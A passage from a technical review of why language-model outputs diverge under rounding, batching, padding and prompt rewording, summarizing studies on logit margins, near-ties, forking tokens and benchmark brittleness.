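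p × (1 − p) × (change in the gap)

The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. The same rounding error of 0.125 in the gap therefore changes a probability of 50% by about 3 percentage points, but changes one of 99% by only about 0.1 points, which is too small to notice.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run could therefore show how vulnerable an output is. They did not test this, and a mid-range probability is only a rough sign that rounding could change the chosen token. For example, a token at 80% with a rival at 20% has a margin of 1.39. Its probability will vary visibly from run to run, but rounding is very unlikely to put the rival ahead.

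The noise was also similar in all four models, on all four processors, and in versions of Google's Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If this holds more widely, some models reproduce their outputs better than others mainly because they have fewer near-ties or write shorter answers, not because they compute more accurately.

The number format clearly affects the size of the noise. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the probability of the leading token varied across configurations before the outputs diverged. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the average standard deviation on A100 GPUs was 0.39 percentage points in BF16 and 0.055 in FP16, a ratio of about seven. This is close to the expected ratio of eight, since neighboring FP16 numbers are eight times closer together than neighboring BF16 numbers.

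Studies disagree about whether output varies more in larger batches. Fu and colleagues found more variation, while Yuan and colleagues found slightly less. This may be because they compared different things. Fu and colleagues kept one GPU and changed the other prompts in the batch, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared different types and numbers of GPUs at each batch size. Neither result supports a general rule that smaller batches reduce variation.

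### Margins where the outputs diverge

An example from Yuan and colleagues shows that a small numerical difference can change the top token. In one BF16 run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, at the same point in the same text, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities implies a logit gap of 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, and the second implies almost no gap. Moving one logit by one step could account for the whole change. Yuan and colleagues also plotted the gaps between the top two probabilities in FP32 and found that they were often minimal in reasoning models.

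Du and colleagues compared the 59 GSM8K prompts on which TinyLlama's outputs differed with the 41 on which the outputs agreed. They examined the first divergence for each of the 59 and a comparable step, chosen at random, for each of the 41. They also compared the hidden state in the two formats. The hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, which the last layer turns into logits.

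| Measurement | Diverging steps | Agreeing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 0.015 | 3.93 |
| Median margin | 0 | 2.69 |
| Distance between the BF16 and FP16 hidden states | 0.999 | 1.052 |
| Error in the direction that separates the top two tokens | 0.025 | 0.026 |

The average margin was about 260 times larger at the agreeing steps than at the diverging ones. A separate trace by Du and colleagues, which measured different steps, gave margins of 0.039 at diverging steps and 5.733 at agreeing steps. A large contrast was inevitable, since small disturbances can flip only near-ties. The last two rows are more informative because the algebra did not require the values within each row to be equal. The hidden states differed just as much where the outputs agreed as where they diverged, and the error pushed no harder toward the runner-up token at the diverging steps. Statistical tests designed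 to detect equality, rather than merely fail to find a difference, supported this for both TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-3B. Measuring the internal error alone would therefore not have shown which prompts were about to diverge.

Comparing the error with the margin worked much better. Du and colleagues predicted a flip whenever the change in the gap between the top two tokens was larger than the margin. The prediction was correct at 88% of steps for TinyLlama and 89% for Qwen2.5-3B, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct at 63% and 55%. Because the rule needs the logits from both formats, it can explain flips afterward but can't forecast them from one run.

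For their main experiment, Du and colleagues needed a signal available during a single run, so they used a margin below 0.001 as the trigger. Of the 59 diverging prompts, 29 had a margin above this trigger at the first divergence. Du and colleagues describe those margins as already decisive and attribute the flips to errors that had built up earlier in the computation, but a margin can be above 0.001 and still be small. The other 30 margins were exact ties and the overall mean was 0.015, so the 29 must average about 0.03. That is close to the typical change of 0.037 in the gap between two tokens, so most of these steps were probably near-ties too.

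The trigger missed them because BF16 margins are usually zero or several hundredths, so a threshold of 0.001 catches little besides exact ties. This also explains why Du and colleagues got the same results with any threshold from 0.0001 to 0.01.

### Where the difference arises inside the model

Du and colleagues argue that the flips arise mainly in the last layer. They estimate that it contributes about 97.6% of the disturbance in the logits, using a formula that combines a worst case for the earlier layers with a typical case for the last one. They present this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and their own experiments suggest that the earlier layers contribute more than this estimate implies.

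In one experiment, they ran TinyLlama in BF16 but replaced the hidden state at a single point with the one from the FP16 run. They used 34 prompts on which the flip recurred when the model processed the whole text from scratch. Replacing the hidden state after any one of the first 21 layers produced the FP16 token on about 36% of prompts, on average. Replacing it just before the last multiplication did so on 71%. That multiplication still ran in BF16, so in those cases the difference in its input was enough to change the token.

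A model generating text stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in its KV cache and reuses them at each step. When Du and colleagues made the model recompute everything instead of using its cache, the two formats chose the same token on 25 of the 59 diverging prompts. Small differences stored at earlier steps had therefore helped cause those flips.

For diverging prompts, the eventual token also tended to reach first place late in the network. When Du and colleagues applied the last layer's weights to the hidden state one layer early, the eventual token already ranked first for 90% of agreeing prompts but only 39% of diverging ones. The top two tokens were nearly always the same in both formats, and only their order differed.

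### Recomputing the close decisions

The main experiment tested whether more precise arithmetic at the close steps would make TinyLlama produce the same output in BF16 and FP16. Du and colleagues applied each change to both runs and counted the prompts with identical outputs, using 100 prompts each from GSM8K and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Change to the computation | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
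|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 36% | 30% |
| Round logits to multiples of 0.001 before comparing them | 41% | 36% | 30% |
| At close steps, recompute the top eight logits in FP32 | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| At close steps, recompute all logits in FP32 | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| At every step, recompute all logits in FP32 | 60% | 56% | 54% |
| Do all calculations in FP32 but store weights in 16 bits | 88% | 88% | 89% |
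| Use FP32 for weights and calculations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Rounding the logits to coarser values had no effect on the disagreement between the two formats, because a logit typically differed by about 0.026 between them, 26 times the width of the rounding bins. Rounding would have helped if the formats had produced almost identical logits and only broken ties differently.

Recomputing the last layer in FP32 can recover gaps between logits that BF16 rounds away. Suppose a BF16 run and an FP16 run both have hidden states that imply logits of about 12.45 for "eggs" and 12.42 for "butter". BF16 rounds these to a tie, which the software may break in favor of "butter", while the FP16 run outputs "eggs". The tie triggers a recomputation in the BF16 run, which restores the gap of about 0.03, so both runs now output "eggs". The hidden states of the two runs differ slightly, but the recomputation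 can still work as long as that difference does not reverse the restored gap.

The margin was below the trigger at 30 of the 59 first divergences. Recomputation made 22 of those 30 outputs match to the end, which raised the share of matching outputs from 41% to 63%. In the other eight, the hidden states differed too much for recomputing the last layer to fix. The two runs can also agree on a token that a full FP32 computation would not choose. At the recomputed steps, 63% of TinyLlama's tokens and 51% of Qwen2.5-3B's matched the FP32 choice, while a random pick between two candidates would match half the time.

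Whether the software recomputed only the top two tokens or more made no difference. This fits the theory that when a very small disturbance changes the top token, the second-ranked token almost always replaces it.

Recomputing every step gives slightly lower agreement, even though each calculation is more precise, because it can make two runs differ at a step where they had produced the same token. Recomputation cannot change the token at a step with a large margin. The risk is at steps where the margin is small but above the trigger and the two formats happen to agree. Suppose that rounding puts "eggs" ahead in both runs, but the FP32 gap is slightly positive for one hidden state and slightly negative for the other. Both runs produce "eggs" if the step is left alone, but recomputing it changes one of them to "butter". Du and colleagues describe this as the creation of a third path through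 the text, which matches neither of the original outputs.

The loss was 1 to 5 points on 100 prompts, well within the uncertainty of any single comparison. But it appeared in all three tests, and again on 200 prompts with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, where recomputing the close steps added 6.5 points and recomputing every step added 2.5. The loss was larger when Du and colleagues extended FP32 to the normalization step just before the last layer, which lowered agreement on GSM8K from 63% to 44%. Doing every calculation in FP32, however, raised agreement to 88%. The harm therefore comes from applying more precision to only part of the computation, not from the precision itself.

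Du and colleagues also tried multiplying all the logits by a constant, which had no effect, as the theory predicts. Running both formats side by side and using FP32 to settle disagreements took twice the computation. It gave 100% agreement because it forces the two to output the same token.

### Limits of the recomputation

Recomputing the close steps helped some models much more than others. The table shows how often BF16 and FP16 outputs matched exactly on GSM8K, using an NVIDIA A10G.

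| Model | Unchanged | Close steps recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 41% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% | 59% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 34% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 0% |

Du and colleagues suggest that the method works best on models whose training left them numerically stable, but they did not examine how the models were trained. The gain for Qwen2.5-3B also varied by GPU, from 3 points on the A10G to 14 on an A100 and 20 on an L4. A ranking of models by how much they gain could therefore change on another GPU.

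The method is more sharply limited by batch size. In a separate series of runs with TinyLlama, Du and colleagues found a gain of 17 points for single prompts, about 7 for batches of two or four, and zero for batches of eight. They propose that the new order of additions leads the model to generate yet another text, but they did not test this separately, so the cause of the failure remains uncertain. Their measurements do not suggest that larger batches fail because they produce larger errors. Going from one prompt to eight changed the hidden state by about 1.3% of its length, similar to the 1.1% change between BF16 and FP16, where the method worked. The failure matters in practice because busy servers often use batches of eight or more.

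Tests with 8-bit numbers show that what counts as a near-tie depends on the disturbance. Du and colleagues first used the 8-bit format FP8 for the last layer only and compared the output with BF16. The median margin at the first divergence rose from zero to 0.0625 for TinyLlama and 0.125 for Qwen2.5-3B. The old trigger of 0.001 fired at only 3 of about 25,600 steps and brought no benefit. With a trigger of 0.25, agreement rose from 30% to 100% for TinyLlama and from 7% to 63% for Qwen2.5-3B.

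That design gave both runs identical hidden states, which is the most favorable case for repairing the last layer. When Du and colleagues used FP8 for all the main matrix multiplications in TinyLlama, only 10% of outputs agreed with BF16, and recomputation added 1 percentage point whichever trigger they used. A wider threshold can find more close decisions, but recomputing the last layer doesn't correct the hidden states it receives.

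### Identical tokens and identical answers

Different text often leads to the same answer. Du and colleagues found that TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 outputs were identical for 41% of GSM8K prompts, but gave the same final number for 58%. On HumanEval, 26.2% of Qwen2.5-3B's programs were identical, but 97.6% had the same result on the benchmark's tests.

The second comparison is much more lenient than the first, because two wrong programs count as agreeing even if they fail for different reasons, while two wrong numbers agree only if they are equal. The agreement is still meaningful because Qwen2.5-3B solved about half of the programming problems. Only 4 of the 164 results changed, all from failure in BF16 to success in FP16, and those are too few changes to show that FP16 is better.

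The same model's results changed more often on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, it solved 9 of 100 problems only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so 19 results changed while the total score moved only from 27% to 28%. A steady benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of stable answers. Du and colleagues found that only 2% of results changed for Llama-3.2-3B when they used the prompt format its developers had tuned it for and its accuracy was 66%, but two cases are too few to show that more accurate models are more stable. Digits were about eight times as common among the flipped tokens as in the text overall, so flips may be especially likely to affect calculations.

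### Text classifiers: a changed calculation or a changed input

Text classifiers assign each text a single label, such as "positive" or "negative", so one flip cannot cause others later in the same output. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 classifiers using two older designs, BERT and GPT-2, in three sizes and on five datasets. They kept the 158 that were clearly more accurate than guessing. Repeating an identical run always gave results that matched bit for bit.

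In FP32, changing the batch size altered none of the labels in 226,104 comparisons. In BF16, it altered 375, mostly where the two leading labels were close in score. The flip rate was 30.6% for margins between them below 0.01 and 0.18% for margins of 0.25 or more. Where the margin was at least 4, which makes the leading label at least 55 times as probable as the next, neither changing the number format nor moving from GPU to CPU altered any label in 3.65 million comparisons.

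A small margin was still a poor predictor of which labels would flip. To catch 95% of the flips caused by batch size in BF16, Kasa and colleagues would have had to flag every prediction with a margin below 0.46, and most of those predictions did not change. Even the largest shift they observed, which moved 56.7 percentage points of probability between labels, left the top label unchanged. This is possible when there are more than two labels, since one can fall from 95% to 39% and still be the most probable. Software that acts only when a probability exceeds 80% would then behave differently even though the label is the same.

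Kasa and colleagues compared this with generated text by having GPT-2 continue three prompts for 128 tokens each, once alone and once in a batch of 32. None of the outputs diverged in FP32, but all three did in BF16. The margins at the first token were 0.017, 0.579 and 2.200, and the outputs first diverged at steps 14, 4 and 9 respectively, so the prompt with the smallest initial margin diverged last. Three prompts are weak evidence, but there is no reason to expect the first margin to predict when a long text will diverge, because every later step has its own margin.

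Other users' text can affect the calculation in some 8-bit integer systems, which choose the size of their rounding steps from the values in the whole batch. An unusually large value in one text then makes the rounding coarser for all of them. Kasa and colleagues found that, in a batch of 256, this changed 14 of 384 labels for GPT-2 classifiers that compare how probable the text is under each label. With ordinary floating-point formats, replacing the other texts in a batch with different ones of the same length left the output identical to the last bit.

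The largest effect came from padding, the filler tokens that software adds to make all the texts in a batch equally long. The models ignore the filler, but it can change the position numbers of the real tokens. In these experiments the filler went on the left, so a 10-token text occupies positions 10 to 19 when padded to 20 tokens and positions 20 to 29 when padded to 30. GPT-2 has a learned list of numbers for each position, which it adds to the representation of the token there, so the same text with different padding gives the model a different input.

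Changing the amount of padding altered 20.1% of the labels from the GPT-2 classifiers (35,591 of 176,778). It altered none of the labels from the BERT classifiers, where the padding goes on the right and the real words keep their positions. Large margins protected less against changes in padding than against rounding. Even when the margin was at least 4, changing the padding altered 51 of 46,006 decisions between two labels and 312 of 74,745 decisions among more than two.

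Kasa and colleagues confirmed the cause by training GPT-2 models that number positions from the first real word. Padding then changed none of 25,986 labels. When they switched the same models back to counting the padding, it changed 5,769 of them. Many newer models avoid this fault because they use only the distance between words. Padding on the left changed none of the 29,463 labels from Qwen3, one of these models. In models that have the fault, more precise arithmetic would not help, because even exact computation would give different logits for the padded and unpadded inputs.

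## Experiments on what follows the first changed token

If a disturbance flips each token independently with a probability of 0.4%, the rate in the worked example of the per-step flip formula, then about 30% of 300-token outputs (0.996³⁰⁰) have no flip, and about 70% differ somewhere.

Real flips are not independent, which can raise or lower the share of outputs that differ. If some prompts are riskier than others, fewer outputs differ. For example, if half of the prompts have a flip rate of 0.8% and the other half never flip, the average is still 0.4%, but only about 46% of outputs differ, because many of the flips fall in outputs that have already changed. Uneven risk within an output makes it more likely to differ. An output with three near-ties, each with a 40% chance of flipping, also averages 0.4% over 300 tokens, but it has a 78% chance of differing.

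Both kinds of unevenness occur in practice. In tests of speculative decoding in BF16, Khan and R found that exact ties made up 1.5% of all positions but 39.2% of first divergences. No first divergence had a margin above 0.375, while the median margin over all positions was 3.12.

*Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), another study of speculative decoding, shows that some prompts are more prone to divergence than others. Checking several drafted tokens in one pass rounds the FP16 logits slightly differently from computing them one at a time. Across nine runs of each of 300 prompts, 94% of the 100-token outputs matched ordinary greedy decoding exactly. If the nine runs had diverged independently, about 43% of prompts would have diverged at least once, but only 15% did. A prompt that diverged usually did so at the same position and switched to the same token, whichever draft model was running. Testing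 more prompts is therefore a better way to estimate how often outputs diverge than repeating the same few prompts many times.

Differences between prompts probably matter more than differences within an output, since Du and colleagues found that TinyLlama's longer answers diverged no more than its shorter ones. The 70% figure is therefore probably too high for a typical set of prompts with that flip rate.

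### Two phases of separation

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, diverge. They added tiny random vectors to the model's internal representation of the prompt, decoded greedily from each altered version, and compared the hidden states of pairs of runs at each step.

About 90% of the pairs separated in two phases. At first, both runs produced the same tokens. The disturbance made their hidden states differ, but the distance between those states stayed small and sometimes shrank. Then the disturbance changed the top token. From that point the runs had different tokens in their inputs, and the distance rose quickly until it leveled off.

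This pattern follows from how greedy decoding works. As long as both runs append "eggs", the disturbance is present only in the KV cache, not in the text. Once one run appends "butter", their inputs differ by a whole word.

The size of the original disturbance matters only until a token changes. Jaca and colleagues followed a disturbance through the model's layers and found that doubling it roughly doubled its effect on the internal values. Once the token has changed, a disturbance that was barely large enough to change it leads to much the same continuation as one that was easily large enough.

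Jaca and colleagues also limited how many earlier tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost immediately. With windows of intermediate length, they again never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window while the runs were still producing the same tokens. With long windows, they diverged after a delay. The altered prompt evidently disturbed every step for as long as the model could attend to it. Rounding has no such fixed source, so the delays in this experiment are a poor guide to how long two runs on different hardware will agree.

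Outputs that diverge can later partly match again. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two thirds of the diverged outputs later shared a run of eight tokens with the original. The earlier text still differs in these cases, and the outputs can diverge again at a later near-tie.

### Whether "chaos" is the right word

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially on average, although the system stays within bounds. The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate of growth. If d(0) is the initial distance between two paths, the distance after t steps is approximately

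d(t) ≈ d(0) × exp(λt)

until it becomes too large to grow further. With λ = 0.1 per step, a difference of one millionth reaches a size of 1 after about 138 steps.

Jaca and colleagues argue that language models show signs of chaos, citing their strong sensitivity to small changes and patterns in the hidden states that resemble those of known chaotic systems. But exponential curves generally fitted the distances they measured poorly, because the distances jumped instead of growing smoothly. They acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the exponent, and propose the time until the first divergence as a more reliable measure.

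A sharper test would be to measure how the first divergence moves as the disturbance shrinks, which would distinguish exponential growth from a wait for the next near-tie. If the disturbance does not grow before a token changes, and exact ties are left aside, the per-step flip formula gives a chance of a flip at each step that is proportional to the size of the disturbance. With the numbers used earlier, a mean shift of 0.2 in the margin flips 0.4% of tokens, so the average wait for a flip is about 250 tokens. A shift 100 times smaller would lengthen the wait to about 25,000 tokens. In a chaotic system with λ = 0.1, the same reduction would delay the separation by only 46 steps.

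In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review of about 200 papers, Farid (2026) points out that the state of a model generating text is the whole text so far. The text gets longer at every step, so the system never returns to an earlier state, and ideas such as a repeating orbit apply only to the most recent tokens. Farid also lists the exponent for text generation as not yet measured.

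Lyapunov exponents are better justified for the modified kind of generation analyzed in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026). The model's next input is an average of all the tokens' representations, weighted by their probabilities, instead of one chosen token. If "eggs" and "butter" each have a probability of 50%, the next input is halfway between their representations. Small differences can then pass from one step to the next without a jump. Jones kept the prompt fixed and fed back only one such average at a time, so the state did not grow either.

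In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this loop could repeat or become chaotic, depending on the temperature and on a vector that Jones added inside the network. In the smallest model, changing only how requests were grouped into batches altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Jones used 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than FP32, but the chaotic loops still separated.

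As the temperature T approaches zero, the loop becomes a simple form of greedy decoding, and its sensitivity then depends on the margin. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the logit gap is multiplied by p × (1 − p) / T to give the change in probability. At a temperature of 0.01, this factor is 25 at an exact tie but only 0.0045 at a margin of 0.10. The loop therefore damps small differences at most steps and greatly amplifies them at near-ties. Jones stresses that ordinary generation, in which the text grows, is a different system. "Chaos" is a measured property of this feedback loop, but only an analogy for greedy decoding's strong sensitivity at particular steps.

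### How often the answer changes

When Du and colleagues changed the number format, 42 of the 59 TinyLlama outputs that diverged ended in a different number. TinyLlama is a small, weak model, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses. A stronger model would probably change fewer of its answers.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, examined the effects of suppressing a single word of the prompt. Their method has four steps:

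- The model answers a question with greedy decoding.
- The software deletes each prompt word in turn and measures how much this changes the average log-probability of that answer.
- Starting with the most influential word, the model judges whether its answer depends on the word, and the software selects the first word that the model considers irrelevant.
- The software sets the stored attention values for that word to zero in every layer, and the model answers again.

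The selected words were mostly connectives, pronouns and other function words. Jiang and colleagues compared Qwen-3.5-4B's two answers to every GSM8K question where the method found a word to suppress.

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| First difference is a number, a logical word or a named entity | 45.3% |
| Reasoning changed substantively, according to a language model acting as judge | 29.4% |
| Final answer changed | 23.0% |
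| Final answer went from wrong to right | 13.5% |
| Final answer went from right to wrong | 4.6% |

The remaining 4.9% went from one wrong answer to another. A different first token therefore usually left the substance of the reasoning unchanged, although nearly a quarter of the answers changed.

The 23.0% is not the chance that a single rounding flip changes an answer. Suppressing the word throughout the second answer disturbs every step, whereas a rounding flip changes one token and the same model then continues from it. Jiang and colleagues also chose the word for its influence, and the choice of word greatly affects accuracy. When they suppressed the most influential word without checking whether it was relevant, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number needed for the calculation. Finally, improvements outnumbered new errors by about three to one,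 and there is no reason for rounding flips to favor correct answers.

The intervention is closer to editing the prompt, but it differs from deleting a word because the other words keep their positions and the model has already used the suppressed word when processing the rest of the prompt. The suppressed word's position also still takes up a share of the attention, although it contributes nothing.

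In one example with a real deletion, Qwen-3.5-4B initially gave "complete" a probability of 14.4% and "significant" 12.1% as the next word after "While they are not a". Deleting the word "and" 17 words earlier lowered "complete" to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely next word. The original margin was about 0.17, and the deletion shifted it by about 0.53. This shift is larger than the largest margin at which Khan and R saw rounding cause a first divergence.

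### Forking tokens

Some token changes affect the rest of the output much more than others. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) calls a token a "forking token" if replacing it with another probable token leads to a very different outcome. Suppose a model is asked who the British head of state is and starts by stating the current year. If it writes "2021", it will probably name Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes "2024", King Charles.

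To find such tokens, Bigelow and colleagues start with one answer, which they may produce by greedy decoding. At each position, they substitute every sufficiently probable alternative token and have the model complete the text many times. A second model extracts the final answer from each completion. The researchers then look for positions where the distribution of answers changes abruptly, using a statistical test that compares the hypothesis of no abrupt change with that of at least one.

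They applied this method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. In one question about actors, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when most of the probability suddenly shifted to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were meaningful words, but others were punctuation marks or spaces, so a flip between two tokens that seem interchangeable can sometimes change the answer.

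Forking tokens need not be near-ties. An alternative with a probability of 10% may lead to a completely different answer, but if the leading token has 85%, the margin is about 2.1 and ordinary rounding will not reverse it. Random sampling would still pick the alternative one time in ten. Conversely, two synonyms may be exactly tied and lead to the same answer. The margin describes how easily a token changes, and resampling describes what happens if it does. The chance that a disturbance changes the answer depends on both:

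chance of a changed answer = Σₜ (chance that the first flip is at step t) × (chance that this flip changes the answer)

A step contributes much to this sum only if it is both a near-tie and a fork. Near-ties and forks may coincide fairly often in mathematical text. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that branches off from a greedy solution at points chosen by the model's confidence. On AIME'24, 83% of these points came in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one, and the tokens were typically digits, variables and operators. Du and colleagues likewise found that digits were especially common among flipped tokens. But competition solutions consist largely of equations, so the 83% means little unless we know what share of all tokens falls in such places. A token's position also does not show that changing the token would change the answer.

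### Instability during reasoning

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tested whether the token probabilities from a single run can reveal that its reasoning is going wrong. At each step t they computed

Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ

The first term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the distribution over next tokens has changed since the previous step. The second, entropy, measures how widely the probability is spread. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 if two tokens share it equally. The score for the whole answer is the highest value of Iₜ.

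The score's AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the full GSM8K test, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.68. The score therefore contains some information about errors but can't reliably identify individual wrong answers.

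Most of that information comes from uncertainty rather than abrupt change. On 300 GSM8K questions with Llama-3.2-1B, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.650 for the highest entropy alone and only 0.511 for the largest change between steps. The score also fails when a model is confidently wrong. On ReClor, a multiple-choice logic test where the same model got only 2.7% of answers right, the few correct answers usually had higher scores than the wrong ones.

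Margins at the most unstable step were small, but a smaller margin did not indicate a wrong answer. In 900 outputs from Llama-3.2-1B, some of them randomly sampled, the average margin at that step was 0.30 for correct answers and 0.45 for wrong ones. A near-tie can occur whether a model is making an error or correcting one.

The timing of peak instability was more informative. Chen and colleagues grouped 100 answers by where instability was highest. Of the answers where it peaked in the first quarter, 46% were correct, compared with 14% of those where it peaked in the second half. They propose that a model needs further steps to settle on a sound line of reasoning, and that late instability leaves too few steps to recover.

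The late group contained only 14 answers, two of them correct, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. A second comparison is more convincing because it covered only the first 50 tokens, so even an answer that peaked late could have had time to recover. Accuracy was 54% for the 13 answers that peaked in the first quarter of that window and 28% for the 53 that peaked in the second half.

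Even so, these are correlations. Difficult problems may cause both late uncertainty and wrong answers, without any failure to recover. Chen and colleagues did not change any tokens, so their results do not show that a late flip is more harmful than an early one. A direct test would force the model to take the runner-up token at early and late near-ties in the same answers, and compare how often the final answer changes.

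## Experiments with reworded prompts: what the margin predicts and what it misses

Most experiments on rewording use multiple-choice questions that the model answers with one letter. The answer then depends on a single step, and the margin at that step is the gap between the two leading letters.

### How much small edits change the results

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited the questions of eight well-known tests in ways that should not change the correct answers. They used four types of edit:

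- Word-level edits, such as typos, split or merged words and extra spaces.
- Padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or newlines at the beginning and end of the prompt. The model reads these characters, unlike the filler tokens that altered position numbers in the classifiers of Kasa and colleagues.
- Augmentation, which adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrases of the question, which GPT-4o wrote.

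A language model judged samples of the edits, and human annotators checked the riskiest kinds. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edited question kept all the crucial information.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the most damaging edit of each type cost, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
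| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are for the worst edit, so a typical edit does less damage. The two commercial models date from 2025, and newer versions have replaced them. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Even so, typos also affected the larger and more capable models in this group.

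Accuracy can hide many changed answers, because some go from wrong to right. Paraphrasing cost Llama 3.1 8B nothing on average, yet its accuracy on the best and worst paraphrases differed by 3.2 points. Romanou and colleagues therefore also examined individual questions. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the share of wordings under which the model answers a question correctly. The variance of all the scores then splits into two parts:

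total variance = (variance of p across questions) + (average of p × (1 − p))

The first part reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second reflects sensitivity to wording. The second part is zero if the model gets each question either right under every wording or wrong under every wording. A question that it gets right under half of the wordings contributes the maximum of 0.25. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each model answered each wording only once, so any random variation between runs counts as sensitivity to wording.

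A single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This can happen when just two models with nearly equal scores trade places, so the figure alone does not imply large movements. But some edits reordered the models considerably. When quotation marks or newlines were added around the prompt, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.63 to 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order.

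The effects of edits also compound, and pairs of edits lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on MMLU by as much as 45%. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped Claude Opus 4.5, whose average accuracy loss from three kinds of word-level edit fell from 2.79 points to 2.38.

### What the margin on the original prompt predicts

If a model gives its top two answers nearly equal probability, a rewording that shifts those probabilities slightly should be enough to change its answer. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this. They put questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, into 12 prompt templates and measured how often three models changed between right and wrong answers. The models gave their top answer the highest probability on the questions with the most consistent results. But Zhuo and colleagues averaged that probability over all 12 templates, so their result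 does not show whether the probability from a single prompt could predict the changes.

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether failures on reworded prompts can be predicted from the original prompt. They took 500 MMLU questions, each with six published rewrites. Some rewrites change the sentence structure, for example to "It is … that …", and others add irrelevant material. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in their original form, and counted a rewrite as a failure if it led to a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8.1%) and Gemma 4 31B on 185 of 2,568 (7.2%).

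The original margin predicted these failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.869 for Qwen3-32B and 0.787 for Gemma 4 31B (0.5 is chance).

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports a similar figure from changing only the order of the answer options. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once at each letter. A question flips if the content of the model's choice changes between rotations. A model that always answers "A" therefore flips, because "A" stands for a different option each time. The researchers then used the probability gap between the two leading options in the original order to separate flipping questions from stable ones.

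| Comparison | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Flipping against all stable questions | 0.848 |
| Flipping against stable questions with right answers | 0.877 |
| Flipping against stable questions with wrong answers | 0.697 |
| Least accurate third of model–benchmark pairs | 0.781 |
| Most accurate third of model–benchmark pairs | 0.908 |

The gap was much worse at predicting whether an answer would change with the order when the stable answers were wrong. Models evidently have small gaps on many hard questions, whether their answers change with the order or stay wrong. The gap therefore works partly by separating easy questions from hard ones. It still did better than chance among questions that models got wrong in every order, so difficulty doesn't fully explain its success.

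Accuracy also limits the flip rate by simple counting. With N questions, K options and an average accuracy of A over the rotations, the model gives N × K × (1 − A) wrong answers. Every flipping question produces at least one of them, since only one option is correct. Therefore

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − A)

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. Ok and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the flip rate, and the correlation held even where this limit had no effect.

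One of their examples shows how the original order can make an answer look more secure than it is. Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose "A" in all four rotations, which was right only in the original order, where "A" was "heat". In the other three, "heat" received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and whichever option was at "A" received the rest. The model evidently favored both the letter "A" and the option "heat". These preferences coincided in the original order, so the margin there probably overstated how strongly the model favored "heat" itself.

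### Why a small edit can be large inside the model

The original margin is the same for every rewrite of a question, so it can indicate that a question is fragile but not which wording will lead to a wrong answer. Of the 399 questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly, it failed 93 under at least one rewrite, but it answered 92 of those 93 correctly under at least one other.

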